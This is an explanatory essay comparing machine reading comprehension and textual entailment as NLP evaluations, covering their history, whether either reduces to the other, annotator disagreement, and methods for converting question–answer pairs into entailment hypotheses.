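# Reading comprehension and textual entailment: whether they test the same understanding, and how each can be converted into the other

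## What does each test ask of a reader?

Researchers use reading comprehension and textual entailment to test how well a computer program understands written language. In a reading-comprehension test, the program receives a passage and answers a question about it. In an entailment test, it receives a text and a statement and judges whether the statement follows from the text. Developers of language models commonly report scores on both. *Machine Reading Comprehension*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Zhao and Wang (2020), describes the two tasks as sharing a goal and as convertible into each other. If that is right, the two scores may measure the same ability.

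A single sentence is enough to show both tests at work: *Mara missed the 8:10 train and took the next one, at 8:40.*

### Questions about a passage

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension*, define the typical comprehension task as learning from examples, each made up of a passage p, a question q about it, and the answer a. The program has to learn a function f such that a = f(p, q). The definition relies on the judgment of native speakers, a majority of whom would have to agree that the question concerns the passage and that the answer is correct and contains nothing irrelevant.

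To turn the Mara sentence into a multiple-choice item (one test question with its text and its correct answer), a test writer might ask *When did Mara's train leave?* and offer the options 8:10, 8:40 (correct) and 9:10. The passage contains two of these times, so a reader can't answer just by spotting a time. The reader has to connect "the next one" with 8:40 and take "Mara's train" to mean the one she caught, which already requires a little interpretation.

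Multiple choice is one of four usual forms, which Zhang and colleagues list together with their customary scores.

| Form | What the reader does | Example from the Mara passage | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap-filling (cloze) | Supplies the missing words | *Mara travelled on the ___ train.* Answer: 8:40 | Accuracy |
| Multiple choice | Picks an option | *When did Mara's train leave?* Options: 8:10, 8:40, 9:10 | Accuracy |
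| Span extraction | Marks a stretch of the passage | *When did Mara's train leave?* Answer: the words "8:40" in the passage | Exact match and F1 |
| Free answer | Writes an answer in any words | *How far apart were the two trains?* Answer: thirty minutes | ROUGE-L and BLEU |

Accuracy is the share of items that the program gets right. Exact match gives credit only for a span identical to an accepted answer, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words. F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the program's words that belong to the accepted answer, and recall R is the share of the accepted answer's words that the program found. If the accepted answer is "8:40" and the program marks "at 8:40", exact match is 0, but P is 1/2 and R is 1, so F1 is 2/3. ROUGE-L and BLEU, which come from evaluating summaries and translations, also reward word sequences that an answer shares with a reference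 answer. They handle rewording poorly. For example, "half an hour" would get no credit if the reference answer were "thirty minutes", because the two share no words.

The forms overlap. Of the 57 comprehension tasks that Zeng and colleagues collected, 29 fit more than one form. Items in the dataset Who did What, for instance, have a gap, a list of options, and an answer that is also a span of the passage. *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards* (2020) defines a gap-filling item as a sentence from which the test-maker has removed a sequence of words, so that the remainder is the question and the removed words are the answer. Putting the answer back produces a plain statement about the passage, which is what an entailment test needs.

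### Statements judged against a text

In an entailment item, the reader takes one text, the premise, as given and judges a statement, the hypothesis, against it. The task is also called natural language inference (NLI), and Poliak (2020) notes in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* that researchers often use the two names interchangeably.

Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini gave the working criterion for entailment in the opening paper of PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). A text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the meaning of the hypothesis from that of the text. The guidelines for a successor contest, NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), still used a similar definition: "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true", where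 T is the text and H the hypothesis.

This is looser than entailment in linguistics and logic, where the hypothesis must be true in every possible situation in which the premise is true. In one pair from the first contest, the premise reports a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The PASCAL organisers pointed out that he could in theory have been badly wounded and died months later, in 1994. They labelled the pair as entailed anyway, because the inference was very probable and their guidelines required no more than that. How much this looseness matters depends on what one takes "following from a text" to mean, and that dispute also bears on whether either task contains the other.

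Most current datasets use three labels, and the Mara sentence as premise can illustrate all of them:

- *Mara travelled on the 8:40.* Entailed: the premise supports it.
- *Mara travelled on the 8:10.* Contradicted: the premise rules it out, provided that both sentences are about the same morning.
- *Mara was late for work.* Neutral: the premise settles it neither way. Mara may have been on her way to work, and the delay may have made her late, but the sentence mentions no job and no hour at which she had to arrive.

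The first contest had only two labels, True and False, and the last two hypotheses would both have counted as False. According to Storks, Gao and Chai (2019), in *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference*, the fourth and fifth contests added the task of recognizing contradiction. The Stanford dataset SNLI, released in 2015 with nearly 600,000 pairs, uses the same three-way scheme. Its makers showed crowdworkers the caption of a photograph and asked for one hypothesis of each kind. Poliak quotes a caption about a woman talking on the phone next to a dog. The caption entails that she is on the phone, is neutral on whether she is walking her dog, and contradicts the hypothesis that she is sleeping. The usual score is accuracy. If the labels are equally common, blind guessing scores about 50% with two labels and 33% with three, so readers need to know the number of labels to interpret a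 score.

A comprehension question requires the reader to find an answer or choose one from a set of options, whereas an entailment hypothesis is a complete statement that the reader only has to judge. Comprehension texts can also be much longer. Premises in the first contest ran to one sentence, sometimes two, while the comprehension dataset NarrativeQA has questions about entire stories and film scripts. The neutral label has no counterpart in ordinary comprehension questions, which are meant to be answerable from the passage. Some comprehension datasets have since included questions that the passage does not answer. Version 2.0 of SQuAD, a large span-extraction dataset built on Wikipedia articles, added about 50,000 of them.

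Storks and colleagues also argue that entailment, unlike question answering, requires a sense of what a typical person would infer, which makes commonsense knowledge essential to it. This contrast seems right for the first version of SQuAD, where the reader could find every answer in the wording of the passage. It is much less convincing for comprehension in general, since they report that about 94% of the questions in Cosmos QA, another comprehension dataset, require commonsense knowledge. The difference therefore seems to be between particular datasets rather than between the two tasks.

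### Where the two tasks come from

Comprehension tests for computers go back to the story-understanding programs of the 1970s. Wendy Lehnert's *What Makes SAM Run?* (1975) described SAM, a program at Yale University that read short stories about eating in restaurants and answered questions about them. SAM used a script, a stored sequence of the events people expect in a familiar situation. In one story, John orders lobster, gets quick service, leaves a large tip and goes. SAM answered that John ate the lobster and paid the bill, although the story mentions neither, because both events were in the script. Asked whether John enjoyed the lobster, it answered "Probably". These answers state what a reader would infer, so early machine comprehension already included the kind of judgement that entailment tests later isolated.

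Two years later Lehnert, in *Human and Computational Question Answering* (1977), called the ability to answer questions about a text "the strongest possible demonstration of text comprehension". Progress was slow for a long time. A system that Hirschman and colleagues built in 1999 for third- to sixth-grade stories was only 30% to 40% accurate. Zeng and colleagues date the turning point to 2015, when researchers found a way to generate very large numbers of comprehension items and trained neural networks on them.

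The entailment task began in 2005, when PASCAL, a European research network, launched a contest to address what looked like the same problem in several applications of language processing. A question-answering system has to recognise that a text supports a candidate answer. A summariser has to detect that one sentence is redundant given the others, and a judge of translations has to check that a translation and its reference each follow from the other. Researchers were working on each application separately, with methods that were hard to compare. The PASCAL organisers proposed entailment as the common core. For example, a text about a visit to "Peugeot's newly renovated car factory" answers the question of what Peugeot manufactures because it entails that Peugeot manufactures cars.

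The organisers of the first PASCAL dataset drew its 567 development pairs and 800 test pairs from seven applications, including reading comprehension. For that portion, annotators wrote hypotheses about news stories as if they were setting a comprehension test for high-school students, who often have to say whether an assertion follows from a story. A comprehension exercise of this kind is an entailment exercise. For the question-answering portion, annotators turned questions and candidate answers into statements, so conversion between the formats dates back to this dataset.

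People did not find the judgements easy. Two annotators agreed on roughly 80% of the pairs, and the organisers discarded the rest, along with another 13% that might have seemed controversial. The published items are therefore the clear cases, and a program's score on them is little guide to how it would do on pairs that readers disagree about. Even on the clear cases, most systems scored between 50% and 60%, and answering True every time would have scored 50%.

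### The claim of 2020

By the time Zhang and colleagues wrote their survey, both tasks had large datasets and neural models did well on them. They say in a few sentences that entailment is, "to some extent" and "in theory", a type of reading comprehension. This claim has three parts.

Zhang and colleagues say that reading comprehension and textual entailment have the same goal, which is for a program to understand what it reads and use that understanding to predict an answer or a label. This is true, but it is also true of other tasks, such as predicting from a film review whether the reviewer liked the film.

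Joint evaluation is the easiest part to check directly, because it concerns what researchers do. Zhang and colleagues list the tests that developers first used on seven well-known language models, including ELMo, BERT and the first GPT. The developers tested all seven on at least one comprehension dataset and on SNLI or GLUE, a collection of tests that includes entailment. The survey attributes this practice to the common goal, but it fits the opposite view equally well. Someone who thought the tests measured different abilities would have more reason to run both, because a second test of the same ability would add little.

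The survey's remaining argument, and its main one, is that items in each format can be rewritten in the other. It gives a one-line recipe for turning entailment into a multiple-choice question, with the three labels as the options, and points to earlier work for the other direction. But many different tasks can easily be rewritten as questions. The same survey lists translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis among the tasks that researchers have recast as questions about a text, and few people would conclude that translating and summarising are one ability. The survey itself separates format from ability when it calls question answering a format and reading comprehension a concept for probing language understanding. Showing that comprehension and entailment are more closely related than translation and summarisation would require evidence of how well conversion preserves the content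 and correct answers, and of how models behave on both versions.

### Three meanings of "the same capacity"

A capacity is the ability that researchers take a test score to measure. The claim that the two tests measure the same capacity can mean at least three things, and different evidence bears on each.

In the logical sense, comprehension reduces to entailment if some rule turns every question into hypotheses whose correct labels determine the correct answer. For example, combining *When did Mara's train leave?* with each of its three candidate answers gives three declarative sentences, called answer sentences. The premise entails only *Mara's train left at 8:40*, so the labels identify the right option. Reducing entailment to comprehension requires a rule that turns hypotheses into questions. This definition of reduction does not involve a model, and a counterexample would be an item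 that no rule can convert while preserving its correct answer.

**Matching verdicts** are consistent answers from one model to the same content in both formats. A model that chooses 8:40 should also label *Mara's train left at 8:40* as entailed and *Mara's train left at 8:10* as contradicted. But it might choose 8:40 as the best of three options and still label the statement neutral when judging it alone. Matching verdicts can also both be wrong, as when a model chooses 8:10 and labels the corresponding statement as entailed.

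Models that do better at comprehension may also do better at entailment. This correlation alone is weak evidence that the two tests measure the same understanding, because larger models with more training tend to improve on most tests, including arithmetic. For stronger evidence, the correlation would have to be higher than general ability can explain, for reasons specific to reading.

None of the three guarantees the others. Reduction can hold while verdicts diverge, because a model may not follow the rule that links the correct answers. Verdicts can also diverge when scores are equal. If a model gets 80 of 100 items right in each format, its 20 errors may fall on the same items both times or on entirely different ones, so it could be right in both formats, or wrong in both, on anywhere from 60 to 100 of the items. Models whose verdicts match perfectly on converted items may still rank differently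 on the standard datasets, where the text to read is a whole film script in one test and a photo caption in the other.

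## Is either task a special case of the other?

In principle, a program that can only judge whether a passage entails a statement could take a comprehension test if someone rewrote each question as a set of statements. A program that can only answer questions could likewise take an entailment test if someone rewrote each statement as a question. The two conversions take different amounts of work, and neither is enough to show that the tests measure the same ability.

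### From questions to hypotheses

Let D(Q, a) stand for the answer sentence made from a question Q and a candidate answer a, such as *Mara's train left at 8:40*. The answer a is correct if the passage P entails D(Q, a). Programs usually produce scores rather than bare verdicts, so Trivedi, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Repurposing Entailment for Multi-Hop Question Answering Tasks*, state the rule in probabilities:

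Pr[a | Q, P] = Pr[P entails D(Q, a)]

The program computes the right-hand side for every candidate and picks the one with the highest score. If 8:10, 8:40 and 9:10 score 0.10, 0.85 and 0.02, it answers 8:40. The program judges each candidate separately, so the scores need not add up to 1. This is useful for datasets such as MultiRC, where a question can have several correct options.

The premise P has to be the whole passage. In an example from Trivedi and colleagues, two sentences together entail that Facebook was launched in Cambridge, but neither does alone, and a third sentence nearly supports Silicon Valley. A program that scored each sentence separately and kept the best score would answer Silicon Valley.

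The number of entailment judgements needed depends on the form of the question. A four-option item takes four. In span extraction, any run of consecutive words could be the answer, and a passage of n words has n(n+1)/2 such runs: n of one word, n − 1 of two words, and so on down to one of the whole passage. A 150-word passage therefore takes 11,325 judgements per question, or 1,455 if answers are capped at ten words. A free answer has no finite list of candidates, so something other than the entailment judge has to propose them, and the reduction covers only the checking of answers.

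The rule is also biased towards vague answers. Suppose a passage mentions that Mara was born in Lyon, France, and the question is where she was born. The passage entails both *Mara was born in Lyon* and *Mara was born in France*. A statement can't be less probable than a more specific statement that implies it, so if the scores behave like probabilities, "France" will score at least as high as "Lyon". Multiple-choice tests mostly avoid this because the test writer controls the options. With open candidates, the rule must also require the answer to be as specific as the question needs.

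Work on the meaning of questions supplies that condition. Charles Hamblin proposed in 1973 that questions "set up a choice-situation between a set of propositions" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), namely those that count as answers. For the question about Mara's train, the set contains the answer sentences *Mara's train left at 8:10*, *Mara's train left at 8:40* and so on. On Hamblin's view, then, the reduction checks which members of the question's meaning the passage supports. Lauri Karttunen narrowed the set to the true answers in 1977.

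In *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers* (1984), Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof treated a question as a partition of all possible situations into groups, where two situations belong to the same group if the question has the same complete true answer in both. If the question is which city Mara was born in, "France" rules out many groups but leaves one for every French city, whereas "Lyon" leaves only one. The same idea covers incomplete lists. If Mara and Tom both missed the train, *Mara missed the train* is true but only partly answers *Who missed the train?* A better version of the rule therefore accepts an answer *a* if the passage entails D(Q, *a*) and *a* settles the question as far as the passage allows.

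### From hypotheses to questions

Converting entailment into reading comprehension takes only one question per hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues propose using the three labels as answer options, which amounts to asking of every hypothesis, *Does the passage support this statement, rule it out, or do neither?* *Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?* (Gardner, Berant and colleagues, 2019) instead turns the hypothesis into a question, such as *Did Mara travel on the 8:40?*, with the answers yes, no and maybe.

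Linguists built FraCaS, an early entailment test of about 350 items, by hand between 1993 and 1996. Poliak notes that most of its hypotheses were originally questions with the answers *Yes*, *No* and *Don't know*, and that Bill MacCartney later rewrote them as declarative sentences.

Gardner and colleagues conclude that question answering is "strictly more general" as a format. They argue that every entailment item can be turned into a question, but that converting a question with some other kind of answer into entailment loses information. The correct answer is easy to turn into an entailed hypothesis, but a dataset also needs hypotheses that the premise does not entail, and these are hard to invent without introducing biases that a model can exploit. They add that a larger range of possible answers gives a model more to learn from in each item. Picking one of three labels conveys at most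 log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits (a bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options), while picking one of 11,325 spans can convey up to 13.5 bits.

This comparison is between one question and one hypothesis. A list of hypotheses can recover most of what a single hypothesis loses, so each format can usually express the other's content. However, it may take thousands of hypotheses to express one question, while one question is always enough to express a hypothesis.

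### From conversion to sameness

To get from here to the claim that the tests measure the same capacity, an argument needs four premises:

1. Every item in one format has a counterpart in the other.
2. The correct answer to the counterpart matches the correct answer to the original.
3. Reaching that answer takes the same work in both formats.
4. The datasets that researchers have built for the two tasks call for similar work.

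Zhang and colleagues assert that the forms convert and leave the other premises unstated.

*Multi-hop Question Answering* (2022), a survey of questions that require several pieces of text, describes a way to convert any comprehension question into an entailment item by using the hypothesis "a answers q". For Mara, the hypothesis is *"8:40" answers the question "When did Mara's train leave?"* But this hypothesis contains the entire question, so a program that can judge it can already do comprehension. If this counts as conversion, every item has a counterpart, but that tells us very little. Conversion into a plain statement about what the passage describes is a more informative test. Many items pass this test without any rewriting. Mishra, Patel and colleagues (2020) report in *Reading Comprehension as Natural Language Inference* that about 44% of RACE, a dataset of English exam questions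 for Chinese school students, consists of gap-filling items that become statements once the gap is filled.

Converting a question and its answer into a hypothesis usually preserves whether the answer was correct. Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018), in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, asked crowdworkers to rate how likely 2,000 hypotheses were, given their premises. The hypotheses came from MovieQA, a set of questions about film plots, and half were based on correct answers and half on wrong ones. The workers rated over 90% of the hypotheses from correct answers as more likely true than false, and about 80% of those from wrong answers as not likely to be true. They placed about half of the hypotheses in each group somewhere between clear entailment and clear contradiction.

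Demszky and colleagues also warn against labeling hypotheses from wrong answers as contradicted and those from unanswerable questions as neutral. For example, a passage that reads "The score was negative" does not answer the question *What was the exact score?*, but it does contradict the hypothesis that the score was 10. Conversion from comprehension therefore yields only two reliable labels, entailed and not entailed.

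Several kinds of item strain even the two-label version.

**The best option need not be entailed.** Take the question *How did Mara most likely feel on the platform?* with the options pleased, annoyed and proud. "Annoyed" is the best answer, but the sentence about the trains leaves all three statements neutral, so the program has to rank the options by score instead of relying on labels. The hypothesis can also include the comparison, as in *Of the three, "annoyed" is the most likely*, but then the judge has to solve the original item to label the new one. RACE has questions of this kind, including one about how old the writer's father most likely is. It also has questions that ask which statement is *not* true, for which the program has to find the option that the passage supports least.

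**Questions about titles and purposes** concern the text itself, whereas the claims in a premise are normally about something else. In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) note that readers of "All your base are belong to us" infer that its author is not a native speaker of English. Readers infer this from the grammar and not from what the sentence asserts, so on their account it isn't entailed. By the same reasoning, a story about a missed train does not entail that *The Missed Train* would be a good title for it. Such questions are common. In the part of RACE that Mishra and colleagues converted, about 12% of questions contain "mainly", "title", "purpose" or "topic". One could repair the conversion by quoting the passage inside a new premise (*A magazine printed the following story*), which makes the text part of what the premise describes, but the premise is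 then no longer the original passage.

Entailment has an advantage in handling **false presuppositions**. *Why did Mara miss the 8:40?* presupposes that she missed it, and she didn't. The passage contradicts *Mara missed the 8:40 because she overslept*, but is neutral on *Mara missed the 8:10 because she overslept*. A comprehension test with a "no answer" option gives that same label to the questions about both trains. Converting entailment items into questions is more awkward. The premise rules out *Mara regretted missing the 8:40*, but a plain "no" to *Did Mara regret missing the 8:40?* suggests that she missed it and didn't mind. Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2021), in *QA Dataset Explosion*, observe that questions from people who really want information are often full of presuppositions and ambiguities. By one estimate they cite, nearly half of the questions in Natural Questions, a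 dataset of Google searches, are ambiguous. An ambiguous question has more than one set of answer sentences, so the converter has to choose between them.

**Contradiction can depend on a shared event.** *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) reproduces an SNLI item whose premise describes a red rally car taking a slippery turn in a race and whose hypothesis is *The car is stopped at a traffic light*. The label "contradicted" is right only if both sentences describe the same car at the same moment. Readers are more likely to assume this when the hypothesis is turned into the comprehension question *Is the car stopped at a traffic light?*, because they expect questions to be about the passage. A reader who would have chosen "neutral" for the original item may therefore answer "no" to the question.

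### Strict or ordinary inference

How many of these cases count as failures depends on how much "entails" covers, and researchers disagreed about that almost immediately after the first PASCAL contest. Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch argued in 2005 for a more precise definition. According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, the three wanted to limit the use of world knowledge and to have annotators separate entailment from two kinds of implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without strictly asserting it. A conventional implicature comes with a particular word, as when "even" in *Even Tom caught the train* suggests that Tom was unlikely to. A conversational implicature comes from what the speaker chose to say. Korman and colleagues give the example *Most of the passengers survived*, which suggests that some died but would also be true if everyone had survived.

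Christopher Manning answered in 2006 that the task should feel natural to people without training, and that programs should model the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. In a talk that year, *Robust Textual Inference*, Manning described the aim as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", using whatever common-sense knowledge is needed. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski find that the field has reached no formal consensus since then but has clearly moved towards Manning's view, as shown by the light instructions crowdworkers received for SNLI and its successor, MultiNLI.

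Each side's definition of entailment causes a different problem for the reduction. If entailment is strict, comprehension is not a special case of it. SAM's answer that John paid the bill, for instance, does not strictly follow from the restaurant story. Many answers in school exams do not strictly follow from their passages either. In a sample of 100 converted RACE items, Demszky and colleagues counted 48 that required inferences about people's feelings and attitudes. If entailment covers ordinary inference, nearly all of these answers count as entailed. But the definition of entailment then depends on what readers would conclude from the text, which is also how people decide whether an answer is correct, so the reduction holds largely because of how researchers defined the task.

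Korman and colleagues also reject the strict definition because it counts too many inferences as entailments, as well as too few. Under it, every text entails that El Paso either is or is not the capital of Texas, and a set of axioms entails theorems that nobody has yet proved. They also find fault with the PASCAL definition, since a person reading "Lions are dangerous" would typically infer that they are reading something, which has nothing to do with lions. They propose instead that a text entails a hypothesis if, typically, a human reader would be justified in inferring what the hypothesis expresses from what the text expresses. Requiring justification brings the definition closer to an exam's answer key, because an inference can be wrong even if most readers would make it.

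On any such definition, additional text can cancel an entailment, which cannot happen with strict implication. For example, *Most of the passengers survived* suggests that some died, but that suggestion disappears if the next sentence is *In fact, all of them did*. A program that labels ordinary inferences sentence by sentence can therefore be wrong about a longer passage even if every label is right for the sentence alone.

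### Pairs without an agreed label

Manning's approach assumes that people draw roughly the same conclusions from a text. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this on 500 premise–hypothesis pairs from five datasets. They showed each pair to 50 people, who used a slider to rate how likely the hypothesis was, from definitely false to definitely true. After they removed unreliable raters and unusable pairs, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

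If disagreement were only noise around a correct label, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve. The researchers fitted both a single curve and a mixture of several to part of the ratings, then checked which predicted the remaining ratings better. Most pairs had one cluster, but in 20% of pairs a second cluster had more than a fifth of the mixture's weight, so raters had divided into camps, for example over whether swatting something has to be forceful.

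Raters disagreed no less when given a full passage, as they should have if their disagreement came from imagining different circumstances to fill in what a single sentence leaves out. In a further experiment, which Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call exploratory, the variance of the ratings was 0.34 when people compared single words, 0.41 when they compared sentences, and 0.56 when the premise was a paragraph. Longer texts are more tiring to rate, which could explain some of the increase. Their measure of how far raters split into groups with different opinions, which is less sensitive to random carelessness, roughly doubled from words to sentences and then stayed level. Since comprehension passages are usually a paragraph or longer, the disagreement can't be dismissed as a quirk of short premises.

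Annotators can disagree about a pair even when it has a correct label. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) studies sentences like *She began the book*, where the reader has to supply an activity such as reading or writing. Annotators disagreed about inferences from these sentences, but the paper attributes this to the difficulty of imagining a different scenario and holds that typically only one label is correct.

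When readers disagree for good reason, there is no single label for conversion to preserve. Multiple-choice questions may hide this disagreement. One reader might put the chance that Mara was annoyed at 80% and call the statement entailed, while another puts it at 50% and calls it neutral. Both would still pick "annoyed" over "pleased" and "proud". If this is common, readers can agree on the comprehension item while continuing to disagree on the entailment item made from it.

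### The same answer by different work

Even a conversion that always kept the correct answer could change what a reader has to do to reach it. In an extreme example from arithmetic, most people need a long search to answer *Which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to give 8,051?* but only one multiplication to check *83 × 97 = 8,051*. The difference is smaller in reading because the evidence is in front of the reader, but finding a span among thousands is still a different task from checking one that somebody else has found. Multiple-choice options reduce the difference by supplying the candidates, though they also let the reader compare them, which may itself affect scores.

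Converting a question and its answer into a statement takes part of the work of understanding the question. Demszky and colleagues use the question *Where does Jim go to buy groceries?* with the answer "Trader Joe's". To write the answer sentence, a converter has to connect "where" with "go" rather than "buy" and add the right preposition. The program that judges *Jim goes to Trader Joe's to buy groceries* doesn't have to do either, but if the converter makes a mistake, the program judges a different claim.

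Demszky and colleagues examined 100 items from each of several converted reading comprehension datasets and 100 from MultiNLI, whose premises come from a range of written and spoken sources.

| What the judgement requires (items out of 100) | MultiNLI (entailment) | SQuAD | NewsQA | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than one sentence of the text | 2 | 27 | 34 | 85 |
| Inference about feelings or attitudes | 5 | 1 | 0 | 48 |
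| Other world knowledge | 5 | 14 | 15 | 68 |

The premise that the datasets require similar work is false for MultiNLI and RACE, and closer to true for MultiNLI and SQuAD. On every row, SQuAD has more in common with MultiNLI than with RACE, even though SQuAD and RACE are both comprehension datasets. Format doesn't explain the pattern, because the researchers counted the RACE items after converting them to entailment items. The entailment format can carry questions that depend on a whole passage, but MultiNLI contains hardly any. Rogers and colleagues make a similar point about span extraction, which people often discuss as a single problem although the datasets that use it require very different things of a reader.

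### Translation as a question

Since researchers also recast translation and sentiment analysis as questions, the argument from convertibility faces the objection that it proves too much. Rogers and colleagues give the examples *What is the translation of X into German?* and *What is the sentiment of X?*

Gardner and colleagues suggest testing whether a task needs the question format by replacing each question with a number and seeing whether the task changes. *What is the sentiment?* fails this test because it is the same for every review, so a program that saw only "1" in its place would lose nothing. The three-option conversion that Zhang and colleagues suggest also fails because its question never varies. The yes-or-no version passes because no one can answer *Did Mara travel on the 8:40?* without understanding the question.

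The best reply to the objection is that conversion between comprehension and entailment keeps the text and the evidence, and changes only how the test elicits the judgement. A reader uses the same words, "took the next one, at 8:40", to answer *When did Mara's train leave?* and to judge *Mara's train left at 8:40*. Posing translation as a question is different, because an English contract contains no evidence about which German words to use. Conversion also fails in the other direction, since no rule turns *When did Mara's train leave?* into a sentence whose translation would reveal the time.

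The reply works for translation, but it can't exclude sentiment classification. *The reviewer liked the film* is a valid hypothesis, and the evidence for it is in the review. Sentiment classification is therefore a special case of entailment in which the hypothesis never changes. A program could do well at it by counting words like "brilliant" and "dull", yet be unable to work out which train Mara caught. So one task can be a special case of another and require only a small part of the ability needed for the general task.

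## How is a comprehension question turned into an entailment item?

To convert a comprehension item, someone writes the answer as a sentence, which becomes the hypothesis, and then labels it. Demszky and colleagues automated both steps. The label comes from the answer key. A right answer gives an entailed item, while a wrong answer, or any answer to a question the passage leaves open, gives an item that is not entailed.

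### Merging the question and the answer

Earlier conversions relied on people to write the sentence. In 2006 CLEF, a European forum for testing multilingual search and question-answering systems, launched the Answer Validation Exercise, a contest for programs that check other programs' answers. The *Overview of the CLEF 2006 Multilingual Question Answering Track* describes turning each question and answer "into the affirmative form" and testing whether the supporting text entails the result. The organisers wrote one pattern by hand for each question, and a program filled in the competing systems' answers. For example, the *Answer Validation Exercise* page, maintained by the Spanish university UNED, gives the pattern *Atlantis is ___* for the question *What is Atlantis*. This way, a person has to understand each question only once, but the pattern can't adapt to the answer, so *Mara's train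 left at ___* works for "8:40" but fails for "half an hour later".

Demszky and colleagues first tried to replace the human writer with rules. For *When did Mara's train leave?* and the answer "8:40", the rules work roughly like this:

1. A parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, identifies "when" as the question word, "leave" as the main verb, "did" as an auxiliary and "Mara's train" as the subject.
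2. English moves question words to the front, so the program has to find where "when" would stand in a statement. It belongs with "leave", so the answer will go after that verb.
3. The program undoes the question's word order. It deletes "did" and gives its past tense to the main verb, which leaves *Mara's train left*. An auxiliary with a meaning of its own would stay and move behind the subject, as when *Where was Mara waiting?* becomes *Mara was waiting*.
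4. It inserts the answer: *Mara's train left 8:40*.
5. It adds any preposition or article that the answer lacks: *Mara's train left at 8:40*.

The second step is harder when the question has two verbs, as in the question about where Jim goes to buy groceries. A program that attached "where" to "buy" instead of "go" would write *Jim goes to buy groceries at Trader Joe's*, which means nearly the same as the correct sentence. The mistake would matter more with the question *Where did Mara promise to meet Tom?* and the answer "the station". A passage can entail *Mara promised to meet Tom at the station*, which gives the place of the meeting, and contradict *At the station, Mara promised to meet Tom*, which gives the place of the promise.

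No simple rule covers the fifth step. Native speakers say that Sam works "at WHO" but "at the UN", and the rule-based system produced "Madonna was born in August 16, 1958". Parsing errors caused only about 10% of the system's mistakes. In *When did the war end?*, for example, the parser can label "end" as a noun because "did" carries the tense and "end" has no past-tense ending.

### Training a program on human answer sentences

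Because the rules could not capture such choices, Demszky and colleagues collected answer sentences written by people and trained a neural network on them. Crowdworkers either wrote a sentence from scratch or corrected a draft from the rule-based system. Neither group saw the passage, so they could not add facts that were not in the question or answer. In samples of 100, 97% of the corrected drafts and 91% of the sentences written from scratch were valid. The researchers still used only sentences written from scratch for evaluation, since edited drafts might have favoured the rule-based system. They collected nearly 100,000 triples of question, answer and answer sentence, about nine in ten of them from SQuAD.

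The network takes the question and the answer and generates the sentence word by word, copying words from either where needed. The table gives the percentage of its outputs that were identical to a human-written sentence, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

| Dataset | Texts | Rules | Network | Network, best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieQA | Film plots | 38 | 44 | 52 |
| NewsQA | News articles | 49 | 49 | 58 |
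| QAMR | Single sentences from news and Wikipedia | 54 | 57 | 67 |
| RACE | English exams | 30 | 44 | 55 |
| SQuAD | Wikipedia paragraphs | 45 | 53 | 62 |

The network's largest lead over the rules was on RACE, where answers often need rewording before they fit into a sentence. Its training data included only about a thousand RACE examples, so it had learned something about English questions beyond those in SQuAD. "Who" questions were the easiest for both systems, because the answer usually goes where the question word is. "Which" questions were the hardest. To convert *Which train did Mara take?*, a program has to determine whether "train" belongs in the answer sentence, and where.

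Exact match is a strict standard because many questions have several good answer sentences. For example, the network produced *Marathon Oil is an example of a corporate sponsor of a basketball team*, and the rule-based system produced the same statement in reverse order. Crowdworkers therefore also rated 100 examples from each dataset on five-point scales. For grammar, human sentences averaged 4.6, the network's 3.9 and the rule-based system's 3.8. For completeness, human sentences averaged 4.8, and both systems came within 0.3 of that. A completeness score of 4 means that a word or two is missing without loss of meaning, and Demszky and colleagues conclude that both systems retain the meaning well.

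That conclusion is too generous, because the completeness scale measures whether the words are present, "regardless of grammaticality", and a sentence can have all the right words in the wrong relations. For *Where is someone overlooked?* and the answer "American society", the network generated *Someone overlooked is in American society*. No word is missing, but the sentence gives an overlooked person's location instead of the place where the overlooking happens. For a question about when Johnson crashed into a wall, the network generated a sentence saying that Johnson "shot" into it. That sentence reads well, so a judge would have no reason to suspect it without comparing it with the question.

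Demszky and colleagues ran the system on all five datasets and released more than 500,000 entailment items. Larger language models later improved the rewriting. Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, trained T5-3B, a pretrained model with about three billion parameters, on the same triples. One of their test questions was *the first vice president of India who became the president later was?* The older rules replaced "who" with the answer, which made the sentence ungrammatical. The new model correctly put the answer at the end. Chen and colleagues used the converted items to check a question-answering system's answers, and *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) still presents their procedure as a way to do this.

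### Errors that change the claim

Chen and colleagues examined 300 cases in which their entailment model had disagreed with the answer key, and traced only 7 to the rewriting of the question. This is encouraging, but it isn't an error rate for conversion, because the sample excluded any garbled hypothesis that happened to receive the expected label. The result also may not extend to longer answers, since the questions came from Natural Questions, SQuAD 2.0 and the trivia dataset TriviaQA, where most answers are a name, a date or a short phrase.

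Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of error. In one, the candidate answer does not fit the question. A question-answering system had answered *How old is the vice president of the United States?* with "Mike Pence", and the converter produced *Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States*. A passage about Pence may well entail that sentence, in which case even a perfect entailment model will approve the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that the converter should first check what the question presupposes.

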